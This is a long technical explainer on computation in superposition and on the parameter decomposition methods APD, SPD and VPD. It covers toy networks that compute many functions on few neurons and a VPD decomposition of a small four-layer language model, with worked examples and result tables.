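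A heuristic ensemble, by contrast, uses many heuristics at once. Nikankin and colleagues ablated 25 matching neurons per layer in Pythia, which suggests that dozens of heuristics are active per layer rather than two or three, although 25 isn't a count of active heuristics. If those heuristics were packed as tightly as the constructions allow, they would interfere heavily with one another.

However, the constructions require each function to be readable by itself, while an ensemble only needs the votes to add up to the right answer. If thirty active functions push towards the same answer, their combined push is thirty times as large as that of one function. If the functions they leak into push in unrelated directions, the interference grows only by the square root of thirty, or about 5.5 times. An ensemble could therefore give the right answer reliably even with too much interference for anyone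 to read its individual heuristics.

### 100 functions on 50 neurons

All of these networks have hand-designed weights, so they don't show whether training would produce anything similar. The main test case for that has a complicated history. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun et al., 2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, and called this compressed computation.

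Each input is usually zero and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. A network without superposition could assign one neuron to each of 50 functions and ignore the other 50. Each ignored function has an average squared error of 1/6, so the average over all 100 is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network did better, which suggested that it was computing more than 50 functions.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. In the original network, each input has its own direction in a residual stream with 1,000 dimensions. The directions are random and only nearly perpendicular, so a little of each input leaks into the other outputs. The neurons have to correct these leaks as well as compute the ReLUs. This makes their real target

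*y* = ReLU(*x*) + *Mx*

where *M* is a mixing matrix that depends on the overlaps. If the directions of inputs 3 and 7 have a dot product of 0.03, the neurons need to subtract 0.03 times input 3 from output 7.

When Bhagat and colleagues set *M* to zero, the network no longer beat the simple solution on sparse inputs. A network trained with a mixing matrix went back to the simple solution's loss as soon as they continued its training without one. This rules out the possibility that the matrix only helps training find a better solution that would then work without it. A completely random mixing matrix also gave an advantage, which grew with the size of its entries up to a point.

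The weights also fit this explanation, since the neurons mostly read and wrote along the 50 directions in which mixing was strongest. Bhagat and colleagues built a set of weights from *M* alone that beat the simple solution but didn't match the trained network's loss or its sparse weights, so they haven't fully explained the network. Their figure of 0.083 for the simple solution also strictly applies only without mixing. The experiments with *M* set to zero avoid that problem and are the strongest reason to doubt that the original network computed in superposition.

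### A short code for each function

In July 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who is also an author of the two earlier papers, returned to the task in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. They removed the residual connection, so there was no mixing matrix. They also replaced the usual L² loss, the average of the squared errors, with L⁴ loss, the average of the errors' fourth powers.

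Two hypothetical solutions show why this might matter. The first has no error on 50 functions and an error of 0.6 on the other 50. The second has an error of 0.45 on all 100.

| | Sum of squares | Sum of fourth powers |
|---|---|---|
| Half perfect, half at 0.6 | 18.0 | 6.5 |
| All at 0.45 | 20.3 | 4.1 |

L² loss prefers the first solution and L⁴ loss the second, because fourth powers punish large errors more heavily.

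The trained networks behaved accordingly. With L² loss, the network learned only half the functions. With L⁴ loss, it learned all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 26 times lower than that of the best solution without superposition. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 had the same effect as 4.

The L⁴ network is also fairly easy to understand. Each function has a codeword, the set of neurons that activate when its input is positive. A codeword has five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to ten to twelve codewords. Input weights are about 0.34 inside a codeword and about −0.02 outside it. The output weights nearly invert the input weights, so each function's output comes from roughly the same neurons that encode it.

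To test this account, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim placed the activations from one input's codeword onto another input's codeword. For every pair of inputs with codewords of equal length, the strongest output was the one for the second codeword. Which neurons are active therefore matters much more than the exact strength of each.

They could also replace all the weights with a description that uses only the codewords and three numbers: one input weight for neurons in a codeword, one for neurons outside it, and a scale for the output. The loss was then 1.13 times that of the trained network. An artificial set of codewords, with five neurons each and little overlap, gave about the same loss, at 1.12 times. So which neurons a function uses is largely arbitrary.

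This is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition. Removing the mixing matrix rules out the earlier explanation, and the codewords resemble the random sparse codes in the construction by Hänni and colleagues. The conditions were favourable, though, since on average only two inputs were active at once. Language models are also trained with a different loss, based on the probability they give to the next token. Since the experiment's result depends on the choice between L² and L⁴, we can't infer from it which solution training with that loss would produce.

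A separate study supports the difference between the two losses. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, trained 400 small networks and measured the cross-talk between features, meaning how much each one disturbs a linear reading of the others. If *F* features share *d* neurons, the average squared cross-talk can't be lower than

(*F* − *d*) / (*d*(*F* − 1))

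For 100 features on 50 neurons, the lower limit on cross-talk is about 0.01, which corresponds to a typical disturbance of 0.1. L⁴ training came within 0.02% of this limit, while L² training ended 19 to 32 times above it. But random codes also reach the limit, so low cross-talk alone doesn't show that a network has learned a clever arrangement.

Borobia and colleagues also calculated how many features can be active before some feature becomes impossible to detect reliably with a linear rule. In the L⁴ networks, this number rose from about 4.5 in the narrowest to 10.5 in the widest, which had 400 neurons. The calculation assumes the worst possible combination of strengths. Detection could still work on typical inputs with more active features, but it is guaranteed for only about ten, well short of thirty.

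### A circuit that uses every neuron

Training can also spread each function across many more neurons. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a layer to compute the AND of every pair of inputs, usually with 1,000 neurons and 100 inputs, three of them active. Every neuron was connected to every input, with a weight close to one of two values, and contributed to every output, whereas Hänni and colleagues had used sparse connections.

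Typical weights were 0.1 for about three quarters of a neuron's inputs and −0.25 for the others. For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four classes. In class A, both inputs have the positive weight, and in class C both have the negative one. In B1, only the first input has the positive weight, and in B2 only the second. With a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs, the activations are:

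| Class | Neither input active | Only the first | Only the second | Both | Weight in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 4 |
| B1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| B2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | −4 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **Weighted sum** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |

The weighted sum in the last row is exactly the AND. For a different pair, the same neurons fall into different classes, so a different weighted sum gives that pair's AND. Other active inputs add noise, which the output reduces by averaging over the many neurons in each class.

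Newgas estimates that the variance of the noise is proportional to *s*²/*d*, where *s* is the number of active inputs, so going from three active inputs to thirty would make the typical error ten times larger. In practice, training began to produce other solutions at about ten active inputs, especially when the layer had no more neurons than inputs. In one of these, the layer output about 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs. When too many inputs were active for the layer to compute ANDs, it added up weak evidence instead, much as a heuristic ensemble does.

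The layer used the dense solution even when it had a neuron for every pair. A shortage of neurons therefore can't be the only reason networks spread functions over many neurons.

*Circuits in Superposition 2* predicts that in deeper networks, each circuit will instead use only a small share of the neurons. The reasoning is that every connection that carries signal also carries noise, and noise from superposition builds up from the second layer onwards. Newgas's network has only one layer of neurons and receives clean inputs. The post also describes a preliminary experiment in which single-layer networks learned dense connections when the inputs were clean and sparse ones when they were noisy. Noise could therefore explain some of the difference between the two results, but it can't explain all of it, because the L⁴ network learned short codewords from clean inputs.

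### What happens to a function when its neurons are removed

In the L⁴ network, we can identify the neurons a function uses, but they don't make a good module. Each neuron in a five-neuron codeword also belongs to the codewords of about ten other functions, and codewords rarely share more than one neuron, so the codeword overlaps with those of about 50 other functions. Ablating the five neurons would remove the chosen function completely, but it would also remove about a fifth of the signal from roughly half of the remaining functions. The result of the selective damage test therefore depends on how much error a function can have and still count as working.

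The dense AND circuit is harder to split into modules. Every neuron contributes to every output, so no group of neurons belongs to one function more than to another. Removing a random tenth of the neurons would make every AND slightly noisier, and the only way to be certain of removing one AND completely is to remove the whole layer.

Both networks still contain separate functions, and we can write down each one precisely. In the L⁴ network, a function is a pattern of input and output weights over its codeword. In the dense circuit, it is a weighted sum over the whole layer. Assigning whole neurons to modules fails because a neuron belongs to many patterns. One could instead look for the patterns in the weights, as parameter decomposition does.

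A list of the neurons that compute a function can also be a poor description of what the function does, because two networks could learn the same 100 functions equally well with completely different codewords. If language models encode heuristics in a similar way, a neuron's labels may partly reflect which functions happened to be assigned to it during training. This is one possible explanation for the arithmetic neurons with several labels, although none of these experiments examined them.

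### From toy networks to language models

The constructions assume that functions are active independently of each other, but arithmetic heuristics aren't. Whenever the rule for results between 150 and 160 is active, as on "226 − 68 =", so is the rule for results between 150 and 180. This could make interference worse, because the errors would add up instead of cancelling. *Circuits in Superposition 2* warns of this for circuits that do similar things. But a network could also reduce interference by placing rules that are often active together on separate neurons and letting rules that are never active together share neurons. The construction already does this within a circuit, where neurons that tend to be active together never overlap.

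Real features don't seem to be spread as evenly as random codes. Borobia and colleagues measured the cross-talk in 40 published weight matrices, mostly from sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's activations into features. All 40 had between 0.6% and 20% more cross-talk than a random code of the same size. Autoencoders trained on a copy of a model with random weights had cross-talk close to that of the random codes, so the unevenness seems to come from what the model had learned.

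Hänni and colleagues prove their results only for features that are either present or absent, and they say it is still an open question whether a significant fraction of the features in real models are sparse. The trained examples are narrower still, with only one layer of neurons and unrelated functions.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim know which neurons each of the 100 functions uses, so they plan to use their network to test whether parameter decomposition can find those functions from the weights.

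## How parameter decomposition splits weights into mechanisms

In the network trained with L⁴ loss, each function is a pattern of weights over neurons that also serve other functions. Parameter decomposition tries to find such patterns by writing all of a network's weights as a sum:

weights = component 1 + component 2 + … + component *C*

Each component has a value for every weight in the network, although most of these values can be zero. If a weight is 5, one component might contribute 3 and another 2, so two components can share neurons and even individual weights.

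*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first method of this kind. It gives the example of a network that has learned that the sky is blue. The neurons that store this fact may be scattered over several layers, but a single component could contain all the weight values that store it. Removing this component should change the output when the network needs the fact, but not otherwise.

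There are infinitely many ways to write the weights as a sum, so the method needs criteria for a good one. In its latest version, it has four:

- The components add up to the original weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- Each component is as simple as possible.
- On any input, one can remove the components it doesn't need in any combination, fully or partly, without changing the output.

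Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input. Otherwise, a decomposition couldn't keep the number of needed components low. Weights can go unused in this way. A weight has no effect when its input is zero, so the output weights of a ReLU neuron do nothing while the neuron is inactive.

### Splitting a 2-by-2 matrix

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, with these weights:

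| | From input 1 | From input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To output 1 | 3 | 1 |
| To output 2 | 1 | 2 |

In the training data, only one input is active at a time, always with a strength of 1. We could split the matrix by column into *A*, the weights from input 1, and *B*, the weights from input 2. Or we could split it by row into *C*, the weights to output 1, and *D*, the weights to output 2. Each pair adds up to the original matrix.

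| Piece | Its output when input 1 is active | Its output when input 2 is active |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | (3, 1) | (0, 0) |
| *B* | (0, 0) | (1, 2) |
| *C* | (3, 0) | (1, 0) |
| *D* | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |

The column split is the better decomposition because the layer needs only one piece for each input, and we can remove the other. With the row split, the layer needs both pieces for every input.

All four pieces are rank-one matrices, each the product of two vectors, written *UV*ᵀ. Each piece takes the dot product of its input with *V*, then outputs *U* multiplied by the result. A rank-one matrix therefore responds to only one direction in its input and writes to only one direction in its output. For *A*, *V* is (1, 0) and *U* is (3, 1).

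The best split depends on the data as well as the weights, so the same four numbers can contain different mechanisms if the network receives different inputs. If the two inputs were always equal, the layer's output would always be a multiple of (4, 3), and one piece with *V* = (0.5, 0.5) and *U* = (4, 3) could produce it alone. The rest of the matrix would respond only to differences between the inputs, which would never occur.

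Parameter decomposition can also split a matrix into more pieces than its rank. In the earlier example of superposition, the matrix that puts three features into a plane has rank two, so a standard method such as singular value decomposition gives at most two pieces. Parameter decomposition can use three, one for each feature, so that only one piece is needed when a single feature is present.

### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

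The method that Braun and colleagues published in January 2025 is called attribution-based parameter decomposition, or APD. It starts with random components and trains them with three losses:

faithfulness loss = average of (original weight − sum of the components' values)²

minimality loss = *D*(original output, output with only the top *k* components)

simplicity loss = Σ λ^*p*, over the singular values λ of the active components' matrices

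*D* measures how far apart two outputs are. APD finds the top *k* components by using gradients to estimate how much each one affects the output, because testing every combination would take too many runs. The singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its separate directions. A rank-one matrix has only one nonzero singular value, so with *p* between 0 and 1, this loss favours components that have low rank and occupy few layers.

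Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks where they had a good idea of what the mechanisms should be. The first network compresses features into fewer dimensions and then reconstructs them. Its mechanisms should be the columns of its weight matrix, one per feature. With five features in two dimensions, the components pointed in almost exactly the same directions as the columns, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 (1 would be perfect). With 40 features in ten dimensions, the similarity was 0.996. But the components were only 89% and 94% as long as the columns. Braun and colleagues suspect this is because the simplicity loss conflicts with the need to reproduce the output.

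The second network had to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. APD found a component for each function. To check them, Braun and colleagues removed half of the components at a time. The output barely changed if they kept the components for the active inputs, but the error was large if they removed those components. Some components also contained part of a second function, so removing them sometimes damaged that function too. This happened more often in a third network, which spread the 50 neurons over two layers.

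APD would be hard to use on a language model. Every component is as large as the network, so a thousand components take a thousand times the memory. Researchers also have to choose *k* without knowing how many mechanisms the network uses on a typical input, and the results depend heavily on that choice. The gradient estimates can also be badly wrong, and then APD trains the wrong components.

### Random masks instead of a top *k*

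Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey addressed all three problems in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (June 2025). Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents. A matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns has about 2.4 million weights, but a rank-one piece of it takes only 3,840 numbers to store. A mechanism that has a higher rank or spans several matrices consists of several subcomponents, which researchers have to group afterwards.

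SPD replaces top-*k* selection with a learned score. For each subcomponent, a tiny network takes the dot product of *V* with the current activations and predicts the subcomponent's causal importance, *g*. A value of 0 means we can remove the subcomponent on this input without changing the output, and a value of 1 means we can't remove any of it.

To train these predictions, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask:

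*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*) × *r*

where *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always has a mask of 1, so it stays in place. With an importance of 0.4, the mask can be anything from 0.4 to 1, and with an importance of 0, anything from 0 to 1. SPD runs the network with these masks and penalises any difference from the original output.

In the 2-by-2 example, suppose input 1 is active and we use the row split. The correct output is (3, 1). If *C* has importance 1 and *D* has importance 0, the masked output is (3, *m*), which is correct only if *m* happens to be 1. The average squared error in the second number is 1/3, so training pushes *D*'s importance up. With the column split, *B* outputs zero whatever its mask is, so its importance can stay at 0.

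SPD has four losses. One makes the subcomponents add up to the weights, as in APD. Two compare the masked and original outputs, one with masks in every layer and the other with masks in one layer at a time. The last is the sum of *g*^*p* over all subcomponents, which pushes every importance down. Without it, SPD could set every importance to 1 and reproduce the output perfectly. SPD doesn't need APD's simplicity loss, because each subcomponent already has rank one and belongs to a single matrix.

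On the network that squeezes features into fewer dimensions, the cosine similarity was now 1.000 for both sizes, and the subcomponents were 99% and 101% of the right length. Bushnaq and colleagues then made the task harder by inserting an identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged, between the two steps. With five features in two dimensions, the right answer is five subcomponents for the features and two for the identity matrix. SPD found these seven, while APD failed on this network.

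### A disagreement about the output weights

In the network with 100 functions, both methods split the neurons' input weights into 100 parts, one per function. APD also split the output weights into roughly one component per function. SPD instead found 50 subcomponents in the output weights, many of which were needed for any given input, and Bushnaq and colleagues interpret them as one large component that serves all 100 functions. If they are right, the functions have separate input weights but share all their output weights, whereas in the six-unit network only the output weights were separate.

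They attribute APD's answer to a poor choice of *k* and point out that SPD reproduces the network's computations more cleanly. That makes SPD's answer more likely to be right, but they also say they didn't originally know which answer to expect. So neither method's answer for the output weights can be checked against an independently known mechanism.

The agreement on 100 subcomponents in the input weights doesn't establish that the network computes 100 ReLUs. Because few inputs are active at once and each has its own direction, nearly perpendicular to the others, splitting the matrix by input has the lowest penalty, as in the 2-by-2 example. This split gives 100 subcomponents as long as every input has some weights that matter, and the neurons could need those weights just to correct the unintended mixing that Bhagat and colleagues found.

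SPD also handled versions of this network with the neurons spread over two or three layers, where it found subcomponents for each function in every layer. APD had struggled with more than two layers. However, SPD's results on these networks varied with the random starting values.

### What random masks miss

In April 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues presented a third method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), and applied it to a small language model. They had found that SPD's random masks could make a decomposition look much better than it was.

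Suppose, for example, that 100 subcomponents have an importance of 0 on some input. Half of them add 0.1 to the right answer's logit and half subtract 0.1, so together they have no effect. With random masks, most of these contributions still cancel, so the logit typically changes by only about 0.3. But if we remove exactly the 50 that subtract, the logit rises by 5. Random masks would almost never reveal that some combinations of these subcomponents can't be removed without greatly changing the logit.

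VPD therefore adds a second kind of mask. To make one, VPD starts from some values of *r* and uses gradients to adjust them so that the masked output is as wrong as possible. The decomposition has to keep the output right even with these masks. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without them, an adversarial search could find masks that made the network's predictions worse than random guessing.

However, an unrestricted search would be too strict. In a network that computes in superposition, inactive circuits add small amounts of noise that normally cancel out. Even if a decomposition had identified every circuit correctly, an adversary could keep all the positive noise and remove all the negative noise, as in the example with 100 subcomponents.

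Bushnaq and colleagues want the search to find systematic faults instead, so when they evaluate a decomposition, they make the search use the same values of *r* for every input in a batch. If the signs of the 100 small contributions vary at random between inputs, a mask that changes one input's logit by 5 will typically change another's by only about 0.7. Training uses a method that needs less compute, which keeps one set of values from batch to batch and adjusts them three times on each batch. The text changes with every batch, so these values can't be tailored to one input either.

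The restriction also fits how someone might use the decomposition. For example, to make a model forget some biology, they would remove the same subcomponents on every input and hope that text on other subjects stays unaffected. Disturbing one unrelated sentence wouldn't matter much.

### The five losses

VPD's total loss is a weighted sum of five terms. In the table, *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is 0 if they are identical.

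| Loss | Formula | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | average *D*(original output, masked output), with the worst *r* the search can find | Unneeded subcomponents are removable in any combination |
| Stochastic reconstruction | the same, with random *r* | The same, for typical combinations |
| Importance minimality | average over positions of Σ *g*^*p* | Few subcomponents are needed at once |
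| Frequency minimality | average over positions of Σ *g*^*p* × log₂(1 + *F*) | Each subcomponent is needed rarely |
| Remainder size | average of Δ² over all weights | The subcomponents add up to the weights |

A position is one token in one of the texts, and the sums run over all subcomponents. For each subcomponent, *F* is the sum of *g*^*p* over all positions in the batch, which is roughly the number of positions where it is needed.

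Δ is whatever remains of a weight matrix after subtracting all its subcomponents:

Δ = *W* − Σ *UV*ᵀ

VPD keeps this remainder as an extra component, so the subcomponents and the remainder add up exactly to the original weights. The remainder can have a higher rank than the subcomponents and could hide a lot of computation. VPD therefore penalises its size and fixes its importance at 0, which means the network has to work without it.

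The exponent *p* falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. This raises the penalty for an importance of 0.5 from 0.25 to about 0.76, while the penalty for an importance of 1 stays at 1. The importances therefore tend to move towards either 0 or 1.

The coefficient on the importance loss is one of the hardest settings to choose. The decomposition collapses and reproduces the model poorly if it is too high, and too many subcomponents count as needed if it is too low. The number of mechanisms the model seems to use on an input therefore depends partly on how much error the researchers accept. SPD has the same problem in the network with 100 functions, where too high a coefficient splits the output weights into about 100 subcomponents instead of 50.

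VPD also replaces SPD's tiny predictors with a single large transformer, which predicts every importance from the activations in all layers. Using all layers matters because something in a later layer can make an early subcomponent unnecessary. Based on the dimensions in the paper, the transformer has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the 67-million-parameter language model it helps to decompose. It's reasonable to worry that a predictor this large does the interesting computation itself.

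### A decomposition that only memorises

Bushnaq and colleagues give an example of how that could happen. For each training datapoint, they make up a component that produces the right output on that datapoint by itself. They give it an importance of 1 there and 0 everywhere else. They then add one last component, with an importance of 0 on all inputs, so that the components sum to the original weights.

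The components in this decomposition form a lookup table of the training data. They contain no information about how the network computes anything, and one could build them without looking inside it. But if we test only the needed components by themselves, the decomposition looks perfect, because the components add up to the weights, each input needs just one, and every output is right.

The smallest possible network makes the fault visible. It has one weight, equal to 2, so it doubles its input. The training data consists of the inputs 1 and 3. The lookup table has a component of 2 for each of them, plus a filler of −2, and these add up to 2 as required. On the input 1, only the first component is supposed to matter:

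| Components left in place | Output on the input 1 (correct: 2) |
|---|---|
| First | 2 |
| First and second | 4 |
| First and filler | 0 |
| All three | 2 |

The output is right if we remove both unneeded components or neither, but wrong if we remove only one. Random masks would reveal this error. The correct decomposition has a single component with value 2, which both inputs need.

The masks also limit what a large predictor can do. It can identify which input the network received, but it can't reliably switch off a subcomponent, because a low importance means only that the subcomponent may be removed. Even a subcomponent with an importance of 0 may be fully or partly active, and the output must still be correct.

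Circuit searches usually apply a weaker test. Chen and colleagues, for example, set everything outside a sheaf to zero, which is one of the many combinations that parameter decomposition tries to cover. Bushnaq and colleagues think it very unlikely that the parts found by earlier mask-training methods would pass a test with adversarial masks.

The stricter rule also changes how we treat components that cancel each other out. Suppose one component adds 1 to a logit and another subtracts 1. Removing both has no effect, so both could seem unneeded in a test that only removes them together. Removing just one changes the output, so both count as important under VPD's rule. That seems right for the counterweights Ahmad and colleagues described, since these are active in the intact model.

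### Combining explanations of single inputs

Removal in any combination also allows researchers to combine what they learn from different inputs. Suppose the network needs the set of components *S*₁ on input *x*₁ and the set *S*₂ on input *x*₂. Every component in *S*₂ that isn't in *S*₁ is unneeded on *x*₁, so leaving it in place shouldn't matter:

output on *x*₁ with *S*₁ ≈ output on *x*₁ with *S*₁ and *S*₂ together

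The same holds for *x*₂, so the combined set works on both inputs. In the lookup table, combining the two components gives 4 instead of 2 on the first input, and 12 instead of 6 on the second.

One could start by explaining single inputs, combine those explanations into an account of how the model closes brackets or chooses pronouns, and continue until the account covers the whole model. Going from single examples to the whole model is difficult for other methods too. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic, calls interference weights a central issue for this step. These are connections that superposition creates as a side effect, and one can often ignore them when explaining a single example.

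How well the combined explanations hold up depends on how robust the decomposition is. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest considering which removals people would realistically want to make, and on which inputs.

### Why rank one doesn't guarantee simplicity

Even a rank-one subcomponent of a weight matrix can contain several mechanisms. Suppose one circuit connects input 1 to output 1 with weight 2, and another connects input 1 to output 2 with weight 5. Each circuit's weight matrix has rank one, and so does their sum, which connects input 1 to the two outputs with weights 2 and 5.

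Bushnaq and colleagues use an extreme case of this, with 64 circuits in layers of only 21 neurons. It seems to come from a construction in *Ping pong computation in superposition*, which divides each layer into blocks and assigns each circuit a pair of them. The signal alternates between the two blocks from one layer to the next. Codes for the two blocks travel with the signal and silence all the other blocks by adding a large negative number. Eight blocks allow 8 × 8 = 64 pairs, enough for 64 circuits, provided that only one is active at a time.

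In the 64-circuit case, groups of eight circuits start from or lead to the same neurons. The weights of each group therefore add up to a rank-one matrix, and a decomposition could use eight subcomponents for the 64 circuits. The importance loss doesn't discourage this, because each position needs exactly one subcomponent whether there are eight or 64.

The frequency loss is there to make the difference. Suppose a batch has 6,400 positions and each circuit is active at 100 of them.

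| Decomposition | Positions that need each subcomponent | Importance loss | Frequency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 groups | 800 | 1 | log₂ 801 ≈ 9.6 |
| 64 circuits | 100 | 1 | log₂ 101 ≈ 6.7 |

Splitting the groups lowers the frequency loss by about 3 and leaves the importance loss unchanged, so training now favours the 64 separate circuits. Cutting a single mechanism in half would double the importance loss and roughly double the frequency loss if every use of the mechanism needed both halves. Memorising each input separately would lower the frequency loss, but the adversarial masks penalise that.

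Merged subcomponents also seem to occur in practice. Some of the VPD decompositions contained subcomponents that appeared to do two unrelated jobs, one when the dot product with *V* was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative.

The logarithm has a theoretical justification. Rounding errors in a frequently used subcomponent affect more inputs, so it must be stored more precisely, and the number of extra bits grows with the logarithm of how often the network uses it. But Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose this form mainly because it worked. They have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent is, and a rank-one subcomponent may be complex in ways the logarithm doesn't capture.

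### Splitting activations instead of weights

The main alternative for MLP layers is the transcoder, a wide replacement layer trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input with only a few features active at a time. Lindsey and colleagues' replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku used similar features. These features describe the activations well, but the transcoder has its own weights, so it's hard to tell which of the original model's weights carry out the computation.

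Transcoders also have no natural number of features. Suppose a layer applies the identity matrix to points in a plane. A transcoder with ten features could assign each one to a range of directions, and one with a hundred could use narrower ranges to reproduce the layer more accurately, which is called feature splitting. SPD found exactly two subcomponents for such a matrix, because any extra ones would have to leave the sum of the subcomponents unchanged and still be removable.

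VPD reproduced the language model's output better than transcoders with the same number of active parts when each method used its standard training objective. The advantage disappeared when Bushnaq and colleagues matched the objectives, although VPD still performed better on tests it hadn't been trained for. VPD can also decompose attention layers, which has been difficult for methods based on activations.

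VPD finds a short description of the weights that the model uses on an input, but a short list of weights can still produce a complicated computation. When two subcomponents feed into the same neuron, their contributions add up before the neuron applies its nonlinear function, so the effect of one can depend on the other. Heuristics that share neurons would interact the same way. In preliminary measurements, Bushnaq and colleagues found signs that these interactions are simpler than the worst case, but they call the evidence far from definitive.

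## What parameter decomposition found, and how an ensemble would test it

Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD to decompose a language model with four layers, six attention heads per layer and 67 million parameters. They trained the model themselves on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. VPD split the 24 weight matrices in the model's attention and MLP layers, which hold about 28 million of the parameters, but did not split the token embeddings.

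VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents. By the end of training, 9,972 were still alive, meaning their average causal importance was above one in a million. At a typical position in a text, the model needed 205 of these, or about 2%. Those 205 give a short description of the model's computation only if the model still works without the others.

### How well the needed parts work alone

Bushnaq and colleagues measured this with the model's usual loss, the average of −log(probability of the actual next token). They also compared each result with the original model's training history. If a decomposition recovers 12% of the training compute, it predicts text as well as the original model did 12% of the way through its training.

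| Subcomponents left in place | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All of them | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

A loss of 2.71 corresponds to a typical probability of 6.7% for the right token, and a loss of 3.02 corresponds to 4.9%. The compute figures look much worse because a model improves slowly late in training. Even an increase of 0.01 in the loss is equivalent to using 18% less compute.

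There is little to compare these figures with. Bushnaq and colleagues cite one earlier result, in which replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder recovered 10%. VPD recovered 8% to 27% when it replaced nearly all of a different model, but the two models may have had very different amounts of training for their size.

The adversarial masks, shared across 128 texts at a time, gave worse results. The table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model's predictions.

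| Steps in the adversarial search | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For scale, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of roughly 8. So after 160 steps, the search has found a set of supposedly unneeded parts whose removal makes the model far worse than that. Bushnaq and colleagues think a much more robust decomposition is possible, though complete robustness isn't the goal. For now, a low importance score is good evidence that the model can do without a subcomponent in most combinations, but not in all.

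### Transcoders and repeated runs

VPD outperforms transcoders when each transcoder is trained to imitate its own MLP layer, but not when the transcoders are trained to reproduce the model's final output, as VPD is. In the latter case, each transcoder can receive either the original model's activations (clean input) or activations that already contain the errors of the transcoders before it. The table shows how much the loss rose when Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers at once, with one transcoder per layer.

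| Method | Tested as trained | Tested the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean input | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on input with errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The best transcoders do better than VPD when the test matches their training but fail badly when it doesn't, which suggests that they learned to compensate for a particular pattern of errors instead of imitating the layers. VPD is stable across both tests. However, its training masks random sets of matrices, which Bushnaq and colleagues say covers situations like both tests, so neither test was entirely unlike its training.

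VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half to four times as many subcomponents available, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. (This figure counts subcomponents active at least once per million tokens, so it isn't directly comparable with the 9,972.) In the transcoders, by contrast, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the number available.

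The number of parts is therefore stable, but the parts themselves vary much more between runs. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with different random seeds and matched each subcomponent with the most similar one from another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for the output vectors *U* and 0.52 for the input vectors *V*. For whole rank-one subcomponents, which have to match in both vectors, it was 0.28, well above the 0.01 measured before training but below the 0.81 that standard transcoders for single layers reached.

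This also weakens another piece of evidence against splitting. Only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest decomposition had more than one match in the largest, compared with 57% for transcoders. That percentage has to be low if few subcomponents have even one close match in another run.

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a model may have many equally good sets of mechanisms rather than a single correct one. If so, two researchers could decompose the same model correctly and still disagree about what its parts are, a problem that circuit discovery also has.

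### One attention behaviour across several heads

Researchers usually study attention one head at a time. VPD splits the weight matrices that all six heads in a layer share, so a subcomponent can belong to several heads, and most do.

An attention head decides how much information to take from each earlier position by computing a score. It compares a query, computed at the current position, with a key, computed at the earlier one. Since VPD splits both the query and the key matrix, the score becomes a sum over pairs of subcomponents:

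score = Σ (*V*_q · *x*) × *I* × (*V*_k · *y*)

Here *x* and *y* are the inputs to the attention layer at the current and the earlier position. *I* measures how strongly query subcomponent *q* and key subcomponent *k* interact in this head at this distance. The model's second layer has only 15 live query subcomponents and 48 live key subcomponents, so 720 pairs account for nearly everything important about where its six heads attend.

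Many language models have a head that mostly attends to the previous token. In this model, one head in the second layer puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and several others in that layer do the same to a lesser degree. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, which interact strongly at short distances in several heads. The query subcomponent is important at 96.7% of positions and the key subcomponent at 99.8%. Ablating this query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them. Ablating any other query subcomponent did not visibly change the average attention pattern.

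If we define modules as heads, this behaviour is spread over most of a layer, but VPD describes it with two rank-one pieces. The heads seem to read mostly different information from the tokens they attend to, so they aren't simply redundant copies. However, the measurements for this differ only slightly from what random matrices would give.

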